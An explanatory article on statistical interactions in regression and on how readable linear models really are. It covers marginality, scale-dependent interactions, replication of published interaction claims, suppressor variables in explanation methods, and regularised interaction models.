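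With three or more switches, the choice also affects the interactions. Suppose the table above is for ordinary soil, and on limed soil the interaction between water and fertiliser is −5 instead of 5. The Möbius coefficient on watering × fertilising is still 5, because it describes soil without lime. The triple coefficient is −10. The Fourier coefficient on watering × fertilising is zero, because 5 and −5 cancel.

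A farmer deciding what to do with a dry, unfertilised field needs the effects measured from that baseline. Someone who wants a general description of the crop's response may prefer the averages, but these give equal weight to every combination, including ones that seldom occur. The average marginal effect weights each combination by how often it occurs. If three quarters of the fields are fertilised, watering adds 2 + 5 × 0.75 = 5.75 on average, rather than 4.5.

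### The principle of marginality

Under the principle of marginality, a model that contains x₁x₂ should also contain x₁ and x₂ on their own, and analysts should not test or interpret a main effect as if the interaction were absent. The statistician John Nelder was among the principle's strongest advocates.

The argument for keeping the main effects follows from the algebra of moving zero points. Leaving out b₁x₁ while keeping the product forces the slope of x₁ to be zero where x₂ is zero. If that zero is arbitrary, as on most test scales, there is no reason to believe this, and someone who measures x₂ from a different point would be fitting a different model. Omitting the main effects also changes what b₁₂ measures. Fitting y = b₀ + b₁₂x₁x₂ to the four yields gives a prediction of 11.67 for each of the first three fields and a b₁₂ of 8.33. Only 5 of this is interaction, and the rest comes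 from the missing main effects.

Some variables, however, have a meaningful zero. The area of a rectangle is its length times its width, so including main effects in a model of area would only add noise. An additive that makes fertiliser dissolve faster should do nothing on a field without fertiliser, which is a good reason to leave out its main effect.

Another objection is that an interaction can exist without any average main effects. If the four outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so that the output is 1 when exactly one switch is on, the −1/+1 coefficients are 0.5 for the constant, 0 for each main effect and −0.5 for the product. In 0/1 coding the same function is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which has both main effects. Whether this function fits the expected pattern therefore depends on the coding. Poelwijk and colleagues similarly note that, for mutations, the absence of lower-order interactions does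 not imply the absence of higher-order ones.

This causes trouble when researchers use marginality as a search rule. Because the number of possible products grows so fast, many researchers first select variables by their main effects and then consider only products of those variables. Turlach designed his function to make this procedure fail. When x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it has no correlation with the outcome, so a search for main effects misses x₁ even with unlimited data, and researchers never consider its square.

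Hao and Zhang reply that the example is unrepresentative, because the search would find x₁ with any number other than 0.5 in the formula. They also show that if the joint distribution of the inputs is symmetric around the means, the first stage recovers the main effects of the centred variables even though it omits the products. This result helps with variables that have such main effects, but not with variables that act only through interactions. Marginality seems a sound default for writing down a model whose variables have arbitrary zero points, but it is a weaker guide to where interactions will turn up.

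### Interactions that depend on the scale

Changing the zero points doesn't affect the highest-order coefficient, but putting the outcome on another scale can make it vanish or change sign. In the farmer's table, watering alone multiplies the yield by 1.2 and fertilising alone multiplies it by 1.3. If the two effects added, a field with both would yield 15, and if they multiplied, it would yield 15.6. A yield of 15.6 would mean an interaction of 0.6 on the original scale and none on the log scale. A yield of 15.3 would mean a positive interaction on the original scale and a negative one on the log scale. The actual yield of 20 is above both 15 and 15.6, so the interaction is positive on both scales.

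Ding demonstrates the same thing with 1,000 simulated observations in which the logarithm of y is the sum of x₁, x₂ and noise. The interaction is not significant in a regression of log y (−0.018, p = 0.57), but it is large in a regression of y (7.4, more than 11 times its standard error). Statisticians call such an interaction removable, but not all interactions are. If water raised the yield on fertilised fields and lowered it on the others, no increasing transformation of the yield could remove the interaction, because such a transformation keeps the yields in the same order.

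Sometimes the science determines the scale. For two proteins that bind to each other, Poelwijk and colleagues call mutations independent if their effects on the free energy of binding add up. *Evolution of high-level resistance during low-level antibiotic exposure*, a study of all 32 combinations of five mutations in bacteria, used the logarithm of resistance because resistance increases multiplicatively. In much of social science and medicine, no theory determines the scale, so "the two causes act independently" has no definite meaning until someone chooses one.

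The problem is built into logistic regression, because the model is linear in the log odds and most readers think in probabilities. In a model with no product term, log odds = −3 + 2x₁ + 2x₂, switching on x₁ raises the probability from 5% to 27% if x₂ is off, and from 27% to 73% if x₂ is on. The interaction in probability is +24 percentage points, although b₁₂ is zero. If the constant is −1 instead of −3, switching on x₁ raises the probability from 27% to 73% if x₂ is off, and from 73% to 95% if x₂ is on, so the interaction is −24 points. Even if a product term with a coefficient of +0.5 is added to this second model, the interaction is still −22 points.

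Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, brought this to the attention of economists. For continuous inputs in a logistic model, the interaction on the probability scale is

b₁₂p(1 − p) + (b₁ + b₁₂x₂)(b₂ + b₁₂x₁)p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

where p is the predicted probability. Only the first part has the sign of b₁₂. The rest comes from the bend in the logistic curve, and when both slopes are positive it is positive below 50% and negative above. The interaction therefore differs from person to person, and the significance test that software prints for b₁₂ does not apply to it. Ai and Norton found 72 articles with interaction terms in nonlinear models in 13 economics journals from 1980 to 2000. None of them interpreted the coefficient correctly, as Norton, Wang and Ai report in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*. By the count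 of Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, the 2003 article was then the tenth most cited economics paper of the century.

The coefficient can be read correctly as a ratio of odds ratios by raising e to the power b₁₂. In the last example, switching on x₁ multiplies the odds by 7.4 if x₂ is off and by 12.2 if x₂ is on, which is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as much. So the interaction is positive in odds ratios, even though it is negative in probabilities. A hospital that wants to know where a treatment will help the most patients should look at probabilities. *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* (Greene, 2010) argues that the tests that followed from Ai and Norton's work are not necessarily informative, and suggests examining the effects without statistical testing. An easy way to do this is to plot the predicted probabilities for several combinations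 of inputs.

### Why interactions need more data

An interaction is a difference between differences, so it collects the noise of all four groups. Ding gives the variance of its estimate in the two-switch model as

σ₀₀²/n₀₀ + σ₁₀²/n₁₀ + σ₀₁²/n₀₁ + σ₁₁²/n₁₁

where each σ² is the variance of the outcome within one group and each n is the size of that group. With N observations split evenly and the same variance σ² throughout, this comes to 16σ²/N. The average effect of watering compares one half of the fields with the other half, and its variance is only 4σ²/N. The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice as large. Detecting an interaction as big as the average main effect takes four times as much data, and detecting one half as big takes sixteen times as much.

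In the farmer's table, the interaction of 5 is about as large as the average gains of 4.5 and 5.5, but it is much harder to distinguish from zero. In a balanced experiment, the −1/+1 coefficients all have the same standard error, so their sizes can be compared directly. The interaction's coefficient is 1.25, and the coefficients for the two gains are 2.25 and 2.75.

Uneven groups make the interaction estimate less precise, because the smallest group contributes most to its variance. If only 10 of 1,000 fields are both watered and fertilised, and the other 990 are split evenly among the remaining three groups, the variance is almost seven times what it would be with four groups of 250. Measurement error also affects products more than single variables. If 70% of the variance of one input and 80% of the variance of another is genuine rather than measurement error, and the two are centred and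 independent, only 56% of the variance of their product is genuine.

### How well published interactions hold up

When x₂ is continuous, the product term also assumes that the slope b₁ + b₁₂x₂ changes linearly with x₂, which is easy to overlook. In 2019 the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Jonathan Mummolo and Yiqing Xu examined whether this assumption holds in published work. They searched five leading political science journals for articles that used linear models and claimed an interaction involving at least one continuous variable. About 40 articles qualified. They could obtain the data and reproduce the results for 22 of them, published between 2006 and 2015, which gave them 46 interactions to study.

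The usual product model can be misleading. In one of their simulations, the effect of a treatment was −5 + 2x², with x between −3 and 3, so it was strongly positive at both ends and negative in the middle. The product model's estimate was a weak, slightly negative interaction.

The other problem they looked for is a lack of overlap. To estimate the effect of a treatment at some value of x₂, a researcher needs treated and untreated cases near that value. One article concluded that authorisation by the UN Security Council affects American public support for foreign policy less when the council's preferences are closer to those of the United States. All the authorised cases were in the lowest third of the preference scale, so the estimates for the rest of the scale came from extending a straight line. Another article reported that publicity about the performance of Vietnamese legislators reduced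 their participation in provinces with high internet use. Removing four observations, less than 0.9% of the data, flattened the line relating the estimated effect to internet use.

Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu propose plotting the raw data first, with a straight line and a flexible curve for each treatment group. They then offer two replacements for the standard product model. A binning estimator splits the sample into three equal groups by x₂ and estimates the effect at a typical value in each. A kernel estimator refits the model at each value of x₂, giving more weight to nearby cases. If the three binned estimates lie close to the product model's line, the line is probably adequate. The estimates were close to the line in a survey experiment on whether the threat of losing an election angers strong partisans more than weak ones. The effect was almost twice as large among the strong partisans.

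Most of the articles did worse. The changes in effect were consistent with a straight line in only about 48% of cases. In roughly 70%, the effect at a typical low value of x₂ was not statistically distinguishable from the effect at a typical high value. The team could check 41 interactions for linearity, a difference between low and high values, and severe extrapolation. Four passed all three tests and seven failed all three.

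The 70% does not mean that 70% of the interactions were imaginary. Splitting a sample into bins reduces precision, and interactions are already hard to detect. The linearity test has the opposite bias, since a small sample may fail to reveal a curve. The sample also included only articles whose data were available, and the team did not consider other evidence in the articles. The figures do establish that the published claims often depended more on the assumption of a straight line than on the data.

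*Interaction Debate* presents a dispute between supporters of binning and supporters of generalised additive models, which replace straight lines with smooth curves. One reason to use curves is that a product term can pick up the effect of a squared term missing from the model. Suppose the outcome is x₁² and x₂ has no effect, but the two inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A regression on x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ then gives the product a coefficient of 0.8. Adding x₁² to the model reduces that coefficient to zero.

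A product term can also pick up the effect of another product that the model leaves out. If tutoring works better for pupils with high earlier marks, and pupils from richer families have higher earlier marks, a model with only tutoring × income will show an interaction with income. Including the earlier mark as an ordinary control doesn't fix this, because the missing term is tutoring × earlier mark. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Interacted Models*, Feigenberg, Ost and Qureshi re-examined 205 estimates from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review* for bias from variables that the researchers had but left out. The omission mattered in about 60% of the papers.

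## Are linear models as easy to understand as they look?

Linear models are the usual example of a model that needs no explaining. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. One of her reasons was that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model itself. A linear model with a few inputs avoids this problem because its formula is the explanation. Anyone can see from the formula whether a bank's model uses race as an input, or calculate what it will predict for a new applicant.

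In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) dispute the view, for which they cite Rudin, that linear models with few enough inputs are inherently interpretable. They object that an input can get a large weight even if it has nothing to do with the outcome.

### Suppressor variables

The argument comes from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. Suppose one sensor records a signal mixed with noise, and a second sensor records only the noise:

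x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

where s is the signal and d is the noise. Let the signal be −1 or 1 and the noise −2 or 2, with all four combinations equally common.

| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The second sensor is useless on its own, because the signal is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever x₂ is. The first sensor on its own explains only 20% of the signal's variance. But x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who measured importance by the size of the weights would conclude that the two sensors are equally informative about the signal.

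Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. The model gives it weight because, for a given reading of x₁, a higher x₂ means that more of the reading is noise and less is signal. x₁ is a collider, like smoking in the stroke example, because both the signal and the noise affect it.

Wilming and colleagues give the example of a blood marker that indicates a disease but has a different normal level in men and women. If the disease is equally common in both sexes, knowing only a person's sex doesn't help predict whether they have it. A good model still puts a weight on sex, to subtract the normal level, and a doctor who sees the weight may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure tends to change with age, so the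 model uses age to correct for this.

Ignoring the small weights doesn't help. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. With only two inputs, this depends partly on the units, and in the paper's example standardising both inputs would always give the informative one the larger weight. With more inputs, standardising may not be enough. If ten sensors all record the signal plus the same noise, and each also has a little noise of its own, the best model roughly averages the ten and subtracts the suppressor, x₂. Each informative sensor then has a weight of about 0.1, and the suppressor has a weight of about −1. Methods that keep only a few nonzero weights don't reliably remove suppressors either, because the model may predict less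 well without them.

### Haufe's remedy

Haufe's 2014 paper distinguishes two directions of modelling. A backward model, such as x₁ − x₂, estimates the signal from the measurements. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in each measurement. In the example the forward model has coefficients of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because the signal enters the first sensor and not the second. Haufe and colleagues call these coefficients the activation pattern, and they showed how to calculate them from the weights:

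a = Σw / Var(ŷ)

where w is the vector of weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and ŷ is the model's output. In the example, the variance of the signal is 1 and that of the noise is 4. The variance of x₁ is therefore 5, the variance of x₂ is 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying each row of the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives

for x₁: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

for x₂: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

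The output is the signal itself, with a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The suppressor has disappeared.

The calculation works because Σw is the covariance of each input with the model's output. Dividing it by the variance of the output gives the slope from regressing that input on the output, with no other variable held fixed. The pattern and the weights therefore measure different relations, much as the −4 and the +5 for tutoring did.

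The pattern can also mislead. Suppose a third sensor records x₃ = s + e, where e is noise that the other two don't pick up. The best model gives x₃ a weight of zero, because x₁ − x₂ is already perfect. But the covariance of x₃ with the output is 1, so its pattern value is 1, the same as that of x₁. A reader couldn't tell from the pattern alone that the model ignores x₃.

### Tests of explanation methods

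Many methods for explaining complicated models score each input by its importance to a prediction. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that popular methods give a suppressor in a two-input classification problem where the best classifier is linear. Most of the methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. These include SHAP, which is based on a rule for sharing credit among the inputs, and LIME, which approximates a model near one example with a linear model and here essentially reproduces the classifier's weights.

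Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input and measures how much worse the predictions become. In the two-sensor example, the mean squared error is zero before shuffling. Shuffling x₁ across many cases raises it to 10, and shuffling x₂ raises it to 8, so by this measure the suppressor is nearly as important as the sensor that carries the signal.

Haufe's pattern and a few other methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to the methods using the correlations in the training data, which most other methods ignore. But using the correlations isn't enough, since a version of SHAP that uses them still gave the suppressor a nonzero score, and its score for x₂ depended on the value of x₁.

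The earlier test by Wilming, Budding and colleagues used 8 × 8 pixel images. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. At each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each. They judged each explanation method mainly by the probability that it scored a random pixel with signal above a random pixel without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

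At the highest signal strength the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but many of the explanations were poor. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP did moderately well, and the pattern and three related methods came close to 1. Some methods, including permutation importance, assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which had no signal, than to the lower left corner, which had only signal and background noise.

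The test favours the pattern, because the researchers counted a pixel as important if it was statistically related to the class, which is what the pattern measures. The methods would have ranked differently in a test of which pixels the classifier needs. Still, the results show that the standard methods would often mislead someone looking for pixels related to the class, even when the model is linear and nearly always right.

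### Extending the remedy to nonlinear models

A nonlinear model has no single vector of weights to multiply by the covariance matrix. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, deal with this by working near one input at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Approximate the model near the chosen input with a linear one, for example by using LIME.
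2. Calculate the linear model's output for real training examples, giving more weight to those close to the chosen input.
3. Regress each input variable on that output, with a penalty that keeps the estimates stable.

They illustrate it with a model that depends on an interaction. Two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, share a source of noise:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁s₂ is positive or negative, and the best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At the point where s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 1, the slopes of this product are 2 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −1 for x₃. A local linear explanation therefore gives x₃ a nonzero weight, although x₃ contains only noise. If the signals and the noise all have a variance of 1, multiplying the slopes by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives (2, 1, 0), so the weight of x₃ becomes zero.

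This cancellation is exact when all the training examples count equally. Weighting them by their closeness to the chosen input changes the covariances. In a very small neighbourhood the inputs hardly correlate, and the pattern reverts to the original slopes. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but large enough to show the correlations that identify a suppressor. Gjølbye and colleagues simulated this example and found a score close to zero for x₃.

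They also tested the method on neural networks that classified images with more than 90% accuracy. One benchmark used datasets of 40,000 images, each 64 × 64 pixels, in which shapes made of four squares were hidden in noise. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. But in the version with moving shapes and correlated noise, two simple edge detectors matched or beat PatternLocal without using the network.

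The second benchmark used 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, a third of them reserved for testing. The researchers measured how far each method's importance scores would have to move across the image to match the true lesions, so lower is better. When they counted every region, PatternLocal scored 0.166, slightly better than LIME (0.171) but worse than all the other methods, the best of which scored 0.101. When they counted only regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal scored best, at 0.102, and LIME scored 0.196. Even then, 83% of the importance that PatternLocal assigned fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a path to the input. The results for integrated gradients varied widely from scan to scan.

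The results are mixed, even though the researchers tuned the methods' settings against the known answers, which nobody has for real data. PatternLocal also needs many training examples that line up with one another, so it suits medical scans but not holiday photographs.

### Is the weight wrong, or the reading of it?

An advocate of linear models can reply that the weight of −1 on x₂ correctly describes what the model computes. If the second sensor fails, the predictions will suffer, and an engineer who relied on the pattern's zero might throw that sensor away. The mistake is to read the weight as a fact about the world rather than about the model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues themselves distinguish inputs that influence a model from inputs that are statistically related to the outcome, and they accept that the inputs with nonzero weights are the ones that influence a linear model.

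This reply seems right but limited, because people often read the weights to learn about the disease, the brain or the applicants, and a short formula isn't enough for that. The same weights of 1 and −1 would mean something else if the inputs were independent, since each input would then contribute its own information about the outcome. The formula doesn't show how the inputs are correlated, which a reader needs to know to tell the two cases apart.

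Even the claim that a model "uses" an input can mislead. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose men and women are equally able on average, but a test underrates women by five points. A model that adds five points to women's scores has a nonzero weight on sex, but its predictions no longer favour men. Deleting the weight to make the model look neutral would bring the bias back. A regulator therefore can't determine from the weight alone whether the model is favouring one sex or correcting for bias in the test.

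The word "change" is ambiguous in a similar way. If someone edits the recorded value of x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, the output of x₁ − x₂ changes, and the weight on x₂ describes that change. But if the noise itself changes, both readings change and the output stays the same.

The suppressor argument therefore shows that a large weight is not evidence of a relation between an input and the outcome, however simple the model. It is still unclear how often this matters. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real data, but the tests described above used artificial ones, because researchers need to know the right answer to score an explanation. Real suppressors are also seldom completely unrelated to the outcome, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score is then unclear. Like a regression coefficient on its own, the pattern does not reveal causes.

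The problem extends beyond named variables such as age and sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that a neuron with a nonzero weight may also be a suppressor. Researchers who interpret the weights of a neural network face the same ambiguity if its activations are correlated.

### Many inputs, and inputs that nobody recognises

The examples so far have had few inputs, each with a clear meaning. Lipton argues that linear models don't deserve their reputation for being easy to understand when either condition fails. As explained in the first section, a linear model with thousands of inputs is too large for anyone to work through. Lipton adds that readers can only understand a coefficient if they understand its input.

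To match the accuracy of a neural network, a linear model often needs inputs that people have engineered from the raw data. The neural network can often use raw or lightly processed data, such as a patient's hourly pulse and blood pressure. An engineered input might be the steepest fall in blood pressure over any six hours, divided by the patient's average. Its coefficient would be exact, but few doctors could picture a one-unit rise in this ratio with fifty similar ratios held fixed. Neither model is easier to understand in every respect, because the linear model's simpler formula depends on more complicated inputs.

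Lipton also warns that a linear model's weights depend on which inputs the modeller chose, as the weight on tutoring did. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

### Do visible coefficients help people?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants recruited online, on whether people understand a model better when they can see its coefficients. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. For each model, some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the two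 models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them.

The two-feature model was about as simple as a useful model can be:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some were given a model that predicted apartment prices, and a comparison group had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

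Seeing the coefficients of the two-feature model helped people guess its predictions, as expected. People who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no coefficients. So Lipton's worry about size applied at eight inputs, at least for people without training. The negative weight on the total number of rooms may also have confused people. It was negative because the model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately.

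Understanding the simple model didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw its two coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's. People with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model itself, so they would have done better to follow it.

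The researchers chose the last apartment because the two-feature model would overvalue it. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model valued it at $1,516,000. They had found this weakness by reading the coefficients, which add $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the same coefficients nevertheless stayed closer to the inflated prediction than participants who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

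The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 participants, it returned, except among those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others. The experiments covered only one task and one kind of model, and the participants were laypeople with little at stake. An expert checking a model for errors is in a different position, much like that of the researchers, who deliberately chose an apartment the model would misprice.

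Experts make different mistakes. Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The illusion of predictability*, asked 257 academic economists to draw conclusions from a simple regression. An earlier version, Soyer and Hogarth (2010), *Econometrics and decision making*, gives the details. The regression had one input, X, and 1,000 observations. Its slope was 1.001 with a standard error of 0.033, and X explained half the variance in the outcome, Y. One question was how large X must be for a person to have a 95% chance of a positive Y.

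The slope is close to 1 and the constant is close to 0, so the average Y is positive for almost any positive X. But individual outcomes vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 29. For a 95% chance that Y is positive, the average must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which requires an X of about 47. Of the economists who saw a standard table of results, 72% gave an X below 10.

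Soyer and Hogarth varied how well the model fitted and how they presented the results. The figures below are the percentages of economists who gave an answer of less than 10.

| What the economists saw | X explains 50% of the variance (correct answer about 47) | X explains 25% of the variance (correct answer about 82) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 72% | 67% |
| Table, scatter plot and standard deviation of the errors | 61% | 41% |
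| Scatter plot only | 3% | 7% |

Economists who had only the scatter plot did far better, although many complained that they didn't have enough information. Many of those who also had the table seem to have relied on it and neglected the plot. Among those who saw a table, neither academic rank nor frequent use of regression was associated with better answers. Econometricians did better than average, but only about half of them answered correctly.

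The economists had confused two kinds of uncertainty. A larger sample would shrink the standard error of 0.033, which measures how precisely the data determine the slope, but not the standard deviation of 29, which measures how much individuals differ. A coefficient known almost exactly can therefore be of little use for predicting any one person's outcome. Only 9% of the economists invited completed the survey, and economics papers rarely address the kind of question it contained, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. But Zhang, Heck and colleagues found the same confusion among experts in later randomised experiments, reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*.

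## What happens when there are many variables and many interactions?

The main effects of 100 variables fit on one page, but the same variables form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The full multilinear model has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Even the pairs are hard to fit. If a dataset has 1,000 rows, infinitely many combinations of the 4,950 pair coefficients match it perfectly, noise included, and the data can't distinguish between them. More rows help, but testing every pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about 250 "significant" interactions in data that contain none. The pairs are also hard to interpret. Reading them at ten seconds each would take almost 14 hours, and the reader would then have to remember them all, because the slope of each variable depends on the values of the other 99.

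Statisticians therefore assume that the coefficients follow some pattern. Any such assumption makes the model smaller but also rules out some models that might be true.

### Sparsity

The simplest assumption is that most coefficients are zero. The lasso, a method from 1996, picks the coefficients that minimise

½ Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ|b|

where ŷ is the prediction, the second sum runs over all the coefficients except the constant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 1, coefficients of 5, −2.5 and 0.8 become 4, −1.5 and 0.

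The penalty produces a short list of terms, but it makes their coefficients too small, and a term it drops may still matter. As the gene experiment in the first section showed, such a model tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. The penalty also treats main effects and products alike, so the model can miss a few main effects among hundreds of products.

### Hierarchy

The principle of marginality, also called strong hierarchy, offers a way to protect the main effects. Under a looser version, weak hierarchy, an interaction needs only one of its two main effects. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, build this into the lasso by giving each variable a budget:

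|bⱼ₁| + |bⱼ₂| + … ≤ |bⱼ|

The method requires the sizes of all the interactions involving xⱼ to add up to no more than the size of xⱼ's main effect. Fitting a model under this exact rule is hard, so the method uses a looser version that lets a strong interaction exceed the limit with an added penalty. Compared with the ordinary lasso, the looser version penalises some main effects less and some interactions more.

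Hierarchy also reduces the number of variables to measure. Ten coefficients can cover four variables and their six pairs, or ten pairs drawn from 20 different variables. When Bien and colleagues classified olive oils by their fatty acids, the hierarchical model with five nonzero coefficients needed four measurements on average, while the ordinary lasso with all pairs and the same number of coefficients needed six.

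The price is that the method may miss variables that act only through interactions. In simulations with 30 variables, 435 pairs and 100 observations, the ordinary lasso predicted better than the hierarchical one when the truth contained only interactions. When the truth also had main effects, but on different variables from the interactions, the hierarchical lasso predicted at least as well, even though it found fewer of the true interactions. Main effects made up three quarters of the signal, and the ordinary lasso had trouble finding them among the products. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model lists the right interactions. (A later section covers whether language models follow a hierarchical pattern.)

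### Low rank

A third option keeps all the pairs but computes their coefficients from a few numbers per variable. Each variable gets a short vector z, and the coefficient on a pair is the dot product of the two vectors:

bⱼₖ = zⱼ·zₖ

If three variables have the vectors (1, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, 1), their pair coefficients are 3, 1 and −3. With two numbers each, 100 variables need 200 numbers instead of 4,950. Estimates also become more stable, because data on any pair that includes x₁ help to determine z₁, and therefore all 99 pair coefficients that involve x₁.

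In exchange, the coefficients can no longer vary freely. For example, if each vector had only one number, and x₁ interacted positively with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, then x₁ would have to interact positively with x₃. The individual entries of a vector also mean nothing by themselves, because rotating all the vectors together changes the entries but leaves every dot product the same, so a reader can interpret only the vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

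Factorization machines, introduced in 2010, impose this formula exactly. Nemati, Huang and Xu (2025), in *LIT-LVM*, only encourage it. They give every pair its own coefficient and add to the usual loss a penalty on the squared gaps between the coefficients and the dot products:

loss = prediction error + elastic net penalty + λ Σ(bⱼₖ − zⱼ·zₖ)²

The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge regression penalties. The method reduces to the elastic net when λ is zero and approaches a factorization machine as λ grows.

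Nemati and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the pair coefficients nearly followed the formula. With 40 variables and 780 pairs, LIT-LVM and the elastic net were both accurate. With 50 variables and 1,225 pairs, there were more coefficients than observations, and the elastic net's error rose far above LIT-LVM's. Giving each variable too many numbers did less harm than giving it too few. In another simulation, they added enough noise to the coefficients to destroy the pattern, and the best value of λ was close to zero.

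On real data, LIT-LVM was the most accurate method, or tied for it, on 11 of 12 regression datasets and 9 of 10 classification datasets. It beat the factorization machine on all 22. On the hill-valley classification dataset, the elastic net without interactions had a 0.711 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding all pairwise interactions reduced this to 0.547, barely better than guessing, while LIT-LVM reached 0.734. Many other gains were tiny, such as an error of 144.47 instead of 144.48 on bicycle rentals. The other methods tested on these datasets were also linear predictors, so the results don't show how LIT-LVM compares with neural networks or boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees.

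In one application, Nemati and colleagues did compare LIT-LVM with a tree-based model. They predicted how long transplanted kidneys would last, using interactions between the tissue types of donors and recipients. LIT-LVM ordered patients about as well as a random survival forest (0.630 against 0.629, where 0.5 is chance), and its predicted probabilities were more accurate. In this version of the model, each coefficient depended on the distance between two vectors, so the researchers could draw a map with compatible tissue types close together. The map is easier to read than a table of coefficients, but they checked it against only six pairs.

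### Curves and heat maps

All these models still use straight lines. Generalised additive models, mentioned earlier, use curves instead, and an extension called GA²M adds surfaces for pairs:

y = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Software plots each curve as a line and each surface as a heat map. To explain a prediction, a reader finds the curve's value at the patient's age, does the same for the other plots, and adds up the results. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, recount how an additive model of medical records linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The likely reason is that hospitals treat patients with asthma more intensively. A doctor who sees that plot can object before anyone uses the model to decide which patients to admit.

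The Explainable Boosting Machine, a popular model of this kind, builds its curves from boosted trees. It fits the single-variable curves first and then adds a limited number of pairs of variables to explain the remaining error. The limit can be high, since the default in a standard software package is five pairs per variable, which gives 500 heat maps for 100 variables.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these plots are often too jagged to interpret or check against what experts know. In Koike's alternative, each term is a single smooth hill or valley over two variables, and the model learns which pairs to use. On data about bicycle rentals, the Explainable Boosting Machine had an error of 99.8 without pairs and 49.4 with them. Koike's model had an error of 66.0 with fifteen hills and valleys, and the better of two black boxes had an error of 40.6. The simple shapes therefore recovered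 most, but not all, of the accuracy gained from interactions. Koike did not test whether people understand the simpler plots better.

### What belongs in the interaction?

A heat map can also mislead if it includes effects that belong to one variable alone. For example, a model could store all four of the farmer's yields (10 and 13 on dry fields, 12 and 20 on watered ones) in the water × fertiliser table and have no main effects. It would make the same predictions as the models in the earlier section, but a reader would conclude that water has no effect by itself.

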